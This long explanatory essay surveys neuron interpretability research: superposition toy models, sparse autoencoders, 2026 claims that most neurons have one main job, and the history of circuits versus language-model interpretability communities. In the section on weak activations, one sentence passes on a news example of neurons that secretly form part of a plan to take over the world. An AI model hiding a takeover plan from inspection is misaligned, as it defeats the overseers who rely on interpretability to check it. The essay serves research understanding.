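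Other neurons look simple only because researchers tested them on one kind of text. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) called this an "interpretability illusion". They ran sentences from several collections, including Wikipedia and books, through BERT and looked at which sentences activated each neuron most. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another suggested a different one. Directions that combined several neurons produced the same illusion.

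Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is *a* + *b*, where *a* measures how much a text is about sport and *b* how old-fashioned its language is. In a year of newspapers, *b* hardly varies, so the texts that activate the neuron most are all about sport. In a collection of novels that never mention sport, the most old-fashioned ones activate it most. A researcher with only one of these collections would label the neuron confidently but incompletely.

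Bolukbasi's warning applies to any method that relies on top-activating examples. It is weaker evidence about the neurons inside a transformer's MLPs, because the "neurons" in that study were coordinates of a BERT layer's output vector. These resemble coordinates of the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

A neuron can be polysemantic for more than one reason. Rotating a layer's axes, as in the dissection experiment, can make every neuron respond to a mixture of features, even if there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* therefore distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in a neuron, from superposition, which is only one possible cause. A comment on that post suggests that a neuron may also seem polysemantic because it represents a single concept the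 researcher doesn't recognize. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics might see no pattern in a neuron that tracks entropy.

### Five features in two dimensions

Circuits researchers came to favour superposition as the explanation. In "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to find out when storing more features than dimensions pays off. One network had to compress five features, x₁ to x₅, into a list *h* of only two numbers, and then recover them:

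h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x₅w₅

estimate of xᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + b)

Each wᵢ is a direction in a plane, and training sets the directions and the constant *b*. The training loss weights some features more heavily than others.

When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

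In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. For directions of length 1, the dot product is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours. The table shows the network's reading along each direction, first with only feature 1 present and then with both features 1 and 3 present. The constant *b* is −0.31.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1: wᵢ · h | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
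| After adding *b* and applying ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3: wᵢ · h | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After adding *b* and applying ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU and the constant remove all the interference. The remaining output, 0.69, is too low, but slightly longer directions and a more negative constant can raise it to 1. With two features present, the network can make serious errors. Here it misses both and gives a positive output for feature 2, which is absent.

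The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present in half of inputs, independently of the others, 81% of inputs contain at least two. That share falls to 8% if each feature is present in 10% of inputs, and to about 0.1% if each is present in 1%. Most features of real data are rare; few sentences, for example, mention Korean cooking or tax law.

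Larger layers have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude, so a layer of that size can hold many more than 768 directions with little interference between them.

This would explain why neurons look polysemantic. If feature 1 points along the first axis of the plane, the first number in *h* rises when feature 1, 2 or 5 is present. Anyone trying to label that number will find that it responds to three unrelated features, even though each feature has its own direction.

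The toy network shows what can happen when features are sparse, but a trained language model may behave differently. The network doesn't apply a ReLU directly to the two numbers in *h*, so they are more like coordinates of the residual stream than like MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained versions that do, and some of the neurons became polysemantic as the features became sparser.

### From neurons to dictionaries

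If superposition is why neurons are hard to interpret, labelling them more carefully won't make them clear, and researchers have to find the directions that represent features. In the toy model, only a few features are present at a time, so a method could search for a large set of directions while using only a few for each input. A sparse autoencoder does this, and Anthropic adopted it after concluding that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

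The method also worked on the original vision model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons in the early layers into simpler features and revealed more curve detectors, at orientations that the known ones covered poorly.

But a dictionary is a second network that only approximates the first. Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks. The approximation leaves an error that nobody can interpret. One concept can end up divided among several dictionary entries (*splitting*), and a general entry can stop firing on cases that a more specific entry covers (*absorption*). For instance, an entry for words beginning with S might not fire on "short" because that word has its own entry. Training dictionaries also takes extra computation, and a lot of it when researchers want to follow a model through its training.

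### Sparse circuits made of neurons

These costs would be worth paying if circuits made of neurons were hopelessly large, as most researchers assumed. Arora's group tested this in January 2026 on subject–verb agreement, where a model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They measured a circuit's performance on a scale on which the full model scores 1 and a model with every component ablated scores 0:

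faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

To measure *completeness*, they ablated the circuit and scored the rest of the model the same way, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points and has no preference when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone prefers it by 3.6 points and the rest of the model by 0.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

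Most of the apparent advantage of autoencoders disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed what they counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's *output*, which already mix all of its neurons together. The group instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, before the mixing, and needed circuits about a hundredth of the size. They suggest this is because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

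Using relevance patching to select the neurons closed the rest of the gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. (The group counted the same neuron at two different words as two.)

A small circuit may still be hard to understand, because each of the 200 neurons could do several unrelated things in other texts. The neurons outside the circuit also keep their average activations, so the circuit only has to account for differences between sentences. A second experiment, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, is more informative about what neurons represent. The group found small sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

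### One main job

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much broader claim that most neurons are understandable as they are. It also argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped write the circuits articles and had started OpenAI's project for labelling neurons automatically.

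The essay counts *poles*, which come from the design of recent language models. Their MLP neurons multiply two weighted sums of the input, *g* (the gate) and *u*:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to 0 when *z* is very negative. With *g* = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if *u* is 2 and −5.7 if *u* is −2. Unlike a ReLU neuron, such a neuron can have a large positive or a large negative activation, and each sign is a pole.

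In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its old ones during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" later also fired on "diy", and eventually on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter pair. Because the meanings are related, a researcher who knows one has a clue to the others, unlike in superposition, where the combination is arbitrary apart from the need to avoid interference.

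The essay also revisits InceptionV1. After years of seeing the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture, Cammarata spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might detect and concluded that it detects a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate it, and round shapes inhibit it. *Zoom In* had presented a car feature spreading into dog neurons as the main example of superposition in a circuit. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from those dog neurons, as one would have to if the network were storing it there.

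InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret, which the essay attributes to the architecture. When Cammarata trained a version with more recent architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds. This is a problem for the superposition account, because a network with too few neurons should start packing unrelated features together.

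Superposition could still occur in some cases. A smaller network might have had to drop rare features, and the features it kept could be the ones that each had their own neuron. The autoencoder results on InceptionV1's early layers also still need an explanation, since some neurons there did separate into simpler parts.

### What a neuron does to the output

Two studies in November 2026 supplied measurements, focusing more on what neurons do than on what activates them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is a co-author. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token.

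The group traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these small circuits into *modes*. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others. The group accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour. It could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom contains anything close to the neuron's concept. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage done by ablating the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated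 neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions are more than summaries of known examples.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream:

contribution = activation × w

Here *w* is a fixed list of numbers, so a neuron always pushes the stream along the same line, forwards or backwards. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the Gospel of John. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the stream. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

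Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread over many neurons, as critics of single-neuron analysis had said, and they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented something related to the fact.

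The 1% figure is narrower in scope than Cammarata's 90%. It concerns a neuron's contribution in a particular case, so a neuron that fires for several unrelated reasons doesn't count against it as long as each contribution makes sense. That standard is reasonable for tracing a computation but less helpful for using the neuron as an alarm.

### How the critics count

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doesn't think the work significantly changes the outlook for interpretability.

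This looseness is hard to avoid because almost any set of examples has something in common, and a person who has decided in advance that a neuron has one function will keep looking until they find one. Sometimes they are right. *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes the case of a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. Once decoded or translated, the addresses and the Bengali turned out to be words with "pr". The V shape is also a good candidate for a single function, because it accounts for pool tables and bullet trains, which "cats and cars" does not.

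"Do it yourself" is a weaker case. Its link to "iy" explains how the neuron came to fire on both, but the two have no useful property in common. Someone who saw the neuron fire would still have to check which of the two had caused it.

Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the share counted as clean. A neuron could detect one thing with positive activations and something unrelated with negative ones, and both poles would count as clean. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean at both poles. Cammarata says the share depends on such choices and recommends treating it as a rough guide rather than something to optimize.

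The earlier figure makes the change look larger than it was. In 2023, OpenAI's labelling project found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, interpretable by its most generous measure. It counted neurons whose descriptions predicted their activations with a score above 0.7. The 90% comes from a newer model, better tools and a judgement about strong activations, so *I Can See Everything* rejects a direct comparison of the two figures.

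In a closer comparison, using GPT-2 XL itself, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the model was the same, most of the change came from the tools and the criterion, but the comparison can't separate their effects. A researcher could separate them by applying the 2023 score to descriptions written with the 2026 tools.

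### The weak activations

Most of these results concern strong activations, but neurons are weakly active far more often. Cammarata thinks a neuron's weaker activations are mostly responses to things related to what activates it strongly. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. *Curve Detectors* had made the same argument years earlier. The neurons it studied responded weakly to edges and angles, and Cammarata and colleagues saw this as a natural extension of curve detection, not a second function.

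Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weak activations matter. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the experts the model had selected and set the other 92.2% to zero. They did not change one expert that is always in use. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

This turned out to be a favourable case. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, both well above 7.8%. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models. But the number of neurons per token grew, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Larger models may therefore have cleaner neurons, but tracing a single prediction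 in them means following more neurons.

An average loss can also hide rare failures. If weak activations matter on one text in ten thousand, removing them barely changes the average, but that text could be the one a safety researcher cares about. Nanda also raises a similar worry, that even if researchers understand some of what each neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, in combination with one for socks, turns out to be part of a plan to take over the world.

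### What survives of the older work

The 2026 results support network dissection's most basic claim, that training gives the neurons' own axes a special role, but they support its labels much less. Dissection's dictionary consists largely of names for objects, materials and textures, and has no entry for a V shape. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata as saying that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. Dissection would label such a neuron with whichever object best overlapped the neuron's activations, and a compositional formula would list several objects joined by OR. Some of the neurons that earlier researchers called polysemantic may have been simple neurons that the dictionary had no word for, though nobody has gone back to count them.

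Even if each neuron has one main job, a concept may involve several neurons, as the findings on facts suggest. Fong and Vedaldi similarly found that, in vision models, combinations of neurons usually identified a concept better than the best single neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without any labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels, so a developer with labelled examples still has good reason to train a probe. Used as steering vectors, the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods.

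Even if individual neurons are interpretable, researchers still need to study directions, because neurons communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream and interference everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, "Toy Models of Superposition" described a real mechanism, but circuits researchers looked for it in the wrong place. Researchers could then interpret an MLP neuron by neuron, but would still need probes, concept vectors or dictionaries to interpret what passes between the layers.

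## Why circuits researchers worked apart, and how the communities met

By 2026 circuits researchers were relying on probes, steering vectors and gradient-based estimates, all of which other groups had developed first. The common complaint that they ignored this older work and then reinvented it is about half right. Olah's group came from vision research and knew that field's methods well. But when the group turned to language models in 2021, it entered a field that already had its own workshop, conference track and causal experiments, and the two communities had little contact for roughly two years.

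### A name for something other than saliency maps

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". In two 2024 social media posts, quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, he explained that he wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from other research of around 2018, notably saliency maps. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, deeply distrusted such maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like this colleague to see that his work was different and give it a second look. At OpenAI, he used the term for his team's goal of understanding how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

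Olah was recalling events from several years earlier, but the timing fits, because the randomization tests that discredited some saliency maps also date from 2018.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first public use of the term "mechanistic interpretability" to the articles on circuits that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. In *Zoom In*, the first of these, the word "mechanistic" appears only in a note on who contributed what, according to which Olah first tried to explain neurons from their weights in 2018. The term became central only after the move to Anthropic. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues defined it by comparison with a programmer's task of turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

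The term distinguished circuits research from other interpretability work in computer vision, which mostly meant saliency maps. Vision also dominated machine learning as a whole. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers referred to the main vision conference as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in natural language processing. Language researchers had occasionally borrowed saliency maps, but they mainly used probes, attention maps and studies of individual neurons. A contrast with saliency maps therefore did not separate circuits research from most of their work.

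### Shared origins in 2018

Olah's own group had used attribution, which scores inputs or neurons by their contribution to an output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in March 2018 while Olah was still at Google, combined it with feature visualization.

The group computed attribution for the neurons of a hidden layer, rather than for pixels as in an ordinary saliency map, and displayed each neuron as an image of what excites it. For a photograph of a Labrador, a user could see how much a floppy-ear detector had contributed to the score for "Labrador retriever", and which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to that detector. To give users fewer items to inspect, the group used matrix factorization to merge neurons that were active together into a few sets for each photograph.

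The group objected to pixel maps because the meaning of a pixel depends heavily on the pixels around it, and because a map usually covers only one class at a time. It also accepted that many attribution methods seemed unreliable, partly because inputs can interact in nonlinear ways. But it considered attribution between adjacent layers sound, because the mapping from one layer to the next is essentially linear. The group next took up a closely related subject, the weights between adjacent layers.

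Several people from the other traditions helped with the article. Its acting editor was Justin Gilmer, a co-author of Kim's paper on concept activation vectors and, later that year, of the sanity checks for saliency maps. The reviewers included Qiqi Yan, who had helped develop integrated gradients, and Guillaume Alain, who had promoted linear probes. Martin Wattenberg, another of Kim's co-authors, gave feedback on the article, on *Zoom In* and on the 2021 paper about transformers. The article compares its attribution to channels with Kim's method, and it cites network dissection, Net2Vec, Grad-CAM and the study of shifted inputs by Kindermans and colleagues. So the circuits researchers must have known about the alternatives, at least in vision.

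### What the circuits papers cite

Two years later, *Zoom In* cited much less of this work in its 44 references. It cited network dissection as part of a small literature on neurons with recognizable meanings, and Morcos's ablation study as an example of sceptical work. It included a few attribution papers among earlier attempts to look inside networks. It did not cite the sanity checks, although it quoted Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote them, as saying in an interview that interpretability doesn't even have "the right definitions".

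The most surprising omission is concept activation vectors. The essay's first claim is that features correspond to directions, and Kim's group had already tested directions for concepts in the same network. Olah's group knew of this work, having cited it in 2018. It may have seemed less relevant because Kim's directions came from concepts that people had chosen, while the essay was mostly about individual neurons and what the network had learned by itself.

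*Zoom In* also doesn't cite the literature on probing classifiers or the dispute over attention. These omissions are easier to excuse because the essay is about a vision model. It does cite a few studies of language models, including one Kim co-wrote on the geometry of BERT's representations.

The group did look elsewhere for methods, but mostly in neuroscience. The list includes six papers on biological vision or its resemblance to artificial networks. Several of the tests for curve detectors, such as showing a neuron artificial stimuli, are classic methods in visual neuroscience. Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for stressing the importance of families of neurons, and for challenging them in 2019 for not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus.

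The 2021 transformer paper by Elhage and colleagues discusses language research at more length. It says that it follows the example of earlier studies of attention heads, discusses the dispute over attention as explanation, and concedes that most of its mathematical observations aren't new. It covers probing only briefly. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they couldn't do justice to the wider research on BERT and referred readers to a review by Anna Rogers and colleagues. They said the overlap with their own work was limited because they were studying models without MLPs, had decided not to investigate the residual stream directly, and preferred a mechanistic approach to "top-down" probing.

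These are fair reasons to leave out probes. But Elhage and colleagues discuss attention heads and probes in their account of research on BERT, and not the causal interventions that Vig's and Geiger's groups had published in 2020. Those experiments were much closer to what they wanted to do.

In their 2022 paper on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues referred readers to the 2021 paper for most of the earlier work on attention and used some of the language research as supporting evidence. Other researchers had found in many models heads that attend to the previous token, which suggested that such heads form reliably. Studies of translation had also described attention to the word about to be translated, which in retrospect looked a little like induction.

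Wang's group, which traced the indirect object circuit later that year, took its main experimental method, activation patching, from the language researchers and credited Vig and colleagues for it. Like many language researchers, the group also used attention patterns to see which words a head attended to, and then checked the result by intervening. Within about two years, circuits researchers had gone from treating this literature as background to building on one of its methods.

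### A different goal and a different test

The circuits researchers worked separately because they wanted to study individual neurons and weights, even if each result covered only a tiny part of the network. Olah and colleagues thought most other interpretability research was trying to give a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

They also disagreed with common ways of judging results. Researchers with a background in deep learning tended to want benchmarks, and those who studied human–computer interaction wanted tests with users. Both mainly measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues preferred to judge the research as a natural science, by whether it made claims about a particular network that an experiment could prove false.

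Circuits researchers were also wary of correlations. Earlier studies had shown that different networks develop highly correlated neurons, but this does not prove that the networks learn the same features. A fur-texture detector in one network, for example, would be highly correlated with a dog-body detector in another, because dogs have fur. Showing that two networks had learned the same feature would require identifying the features and then comparing the weights that produce them. The same objection applies to probes.

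This explains why circuits researchers didn't simply adopt probes and neuron labels, but not why they paid so little attention to the people who had criticized those methods from within. Language researchers had already developed control tasks for probes, erased properties from a model's activations, and swapped activations between inputs. The sanity checks also came from people who worked on saliency methods. And the circuits researchers' own evidence was more like that of other methods than their stated standard would suggest. Of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues offer for curve detectors, three use the weights and four concern only what makes the neurons fire, which network dissection also examines.

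### Two communities studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks back to 2016. Many of these researchers struggled at first to find an audience. That changed with BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, which was first held in November 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at ACL conferences. In 2020 the ACL's main conference added an interpretability track.

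Most people who joined circuits research after it moved to language models came from elsewhere, and some had no background in machine learning. Many joined because they believed that language models could pose an existential risk and that understanding the models better might reduce it. From 2021, the training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) became one of the main ways people entered the field.

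They also published differently. Until mid-2023, most of their results appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. A forum post, *Transformer Circuits*, announced Anthropic's first paper on transformers and a set of YouTube videos, which it recommended as an introduction to the work. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might speed up dangerous capabilities.

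Olsson and colleagues still invited outside researchers to comment on their paper, and printed the replies. One came from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who had replaced the attention scores of heads in a two-layer model with idealized versions. When a previous-token head attended only to the previous token, the model kept 99% of the benefit that the head normally provided. A simple rule for the induction head kept about 65%, and extending that rule to match longer sequences added another 10%. This check was more demanding than most peer reviewers would attempt, but the people invited were already working on induction heads and were unlikely to point out relevant work in the NLP literature.

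The two sides could easily misread each other. Circuits researchers may have taken language researchers' absence from their forums as a lack of interest, when many of them didn't know the forums existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident. The goals of circuits research had been new in computer vision, but in language they directly continued the work of an existing field. Saphra and Wiegreffe both belong to that field, and Wiegreffe took part in the dispute over attention, so this is partly one side's view. But they thank Olah and Neel Nanda for discussing the paper with them. They also credit the work on induction heads as an advance, because it explained how pairs of heads interact, while earlier studies had described heads one at a time.

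Saying that circuits research directly continued the work of language researchers is a little too strong, because few of them had tried to derive an algorithm from a model's weights. They had wanted to know what the model represents and which components matter. The description fits circuits work based on patching much better.

### The complaints of 2023

In 2023, papers labeled mechanistic interpretability began to appear at academic conferences, and language researchers started complaining in public. Jacob Andreas, who had worked on compositional explanations of neurons, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and a co-author of Vig's paper, wrote that one new paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Shauli Ravfogel, who had worked on amnesic probing, made a similar point about another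 paper.

These complaints are better evidence about the wider group of newcomers than against Olah's group. Belinkov was writing about the representation engineering paper, which Zou and colleagues presented as an alternative to circuits. Ravfogel made an exception for the part about autoencoders, although he suspected it was unnecessary for many of the findings. Many of the newcomers had started with the circuits papers and gone on to later work from there.

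The language researchers' rules also kept people away. The ACL restricted when authors could post preprints of papers under review, which was a problem for people used to sharing results immediately. Michael Saxon, one of those who complained, said this policy drove young researchers to other conferences. The ACL has since changed the policy.

Belinkov also publicly invited the newcomers to submit their work to language conferences, even if they disagreed with other approaches. The 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop then held a panel on mechanistic interpretability and asked some of them to take part. Nanda, one of the best-known circuits researchers, conceded that they were engaging more with academic conferences but not with the specialized language venues. The panel doesn't seem to have changed this much. In slides from 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic interpretability researchers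 still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP.

### What "mechanistic" came to mean

By then the term had become hard to define. In his popular 2022 guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and said that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not Meng's method of editing facts, although that method came from the same paper he credited for patching.

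Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that were in use in 2024. The table applies them to four pieces of work.

| Meaning | Olsson's induction heads | Vig's causal mediation | Hewitt and Manning's structural probe | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds causal mechanisms inside the network | yes | yes | no | no |
| Describes anything inside the network | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | yes | no | no | no |
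| Any interpretability research | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Vig's work fits the strictest of these technical definitions, and its method became central to circuits research, yet because of who wrote it, many people wouldn't have called it mechanistic. Some researchers have proposed an even stricter definition, which requires explaining the complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude the induction heads paper too, because it explains only part of the path.

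The broadest meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" spread partly because language researchers had good reasons to use the term for work they were already doing. Students were excited about the field, and charities were giving millions of dollars in grants for it. In his 2024 posts, Olah observed without objecting that the label had become an umbrella term.

The 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues covered probes alongside sparse autoencoders, and in 2026 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML accepted work on linear probes. People now often call the original programme of reverse-engineering networks "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, in contrast to the pragmatic approach that DeepMind's team adopted in 2025. Barez and colleagues list the ambitious approach as one of six research orientations in their November 2026 survey. Their overview of the field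 puts probing and mechanistic methods under separate headings, but their later account of mechanistic methods has a long section on probing that includes control tasks and amnesic probing.

Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps. But because of this change, the term now covers attribution patching, a standard tool that multiplies activations by gradients, as some saliency methods do.

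### How far the communities have merged

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that a shared name can hide how much people still work separately. The methods converged first. Both communities were using patching by 2022, when language researchers still had little contact with the forums. Later exchanges went both ways, and some language researchers took up the idea of circuits.

The two groups' venues converged more slowly, and only in part. The organizers of the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, in 2024, included Nanda, the language researcher Mor Geva, and Atticus Geiger, who had developed interchange interventions. But this was a new workshop at a machine-learning conference, so the groups were meeting mostly on neutral ground. Their interests also still differed in some ways. Language researchers were more likely to use linguistics and automata theory, while circuits researchers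 were particularly interested in how abilities develop during training.

The 2026 survey is the best sign of a common field. Its lead author, Fazl Barez, had helped to organize the 2024 workshop. His co-authors include Naomi Saphra; Yanai Elazar, who had worked on amnesic probing; Sara Hooker, who had tested saliency maps by retraining networks; and Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on both feature visualization and linear probes. No one who wrote *Zoom In* or the 2021 transformer paper took part. The survey therefore shows that many researchers from the older traditions have accepted the name, but it is weaker evidence of whether Olah's original colleagues now read the older literature.

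In a history like this, resemblance is also easy to mistake for influence. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as built directly on decades of research into sparse coding, which is a case of influence. But they say only that recent work on circuits "resonates" with attempts in the 1990s to extract simple automata from recurrent networks. Today's researchers could have arrived at similar ideas without knowing the earlier ones.

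Citation habits have probably changed least. Wu's 2025 history of steering, for instance, doesn't mention concept activation vectors. Such an omission may only be unfair to earlier researchers, but people who miss a known control can lose years of work. Language researchers were comparing probes on trained and untrained networks in 2018, seven years before Heap and colleagues ran the same check on sparse autoencoders in large language models.
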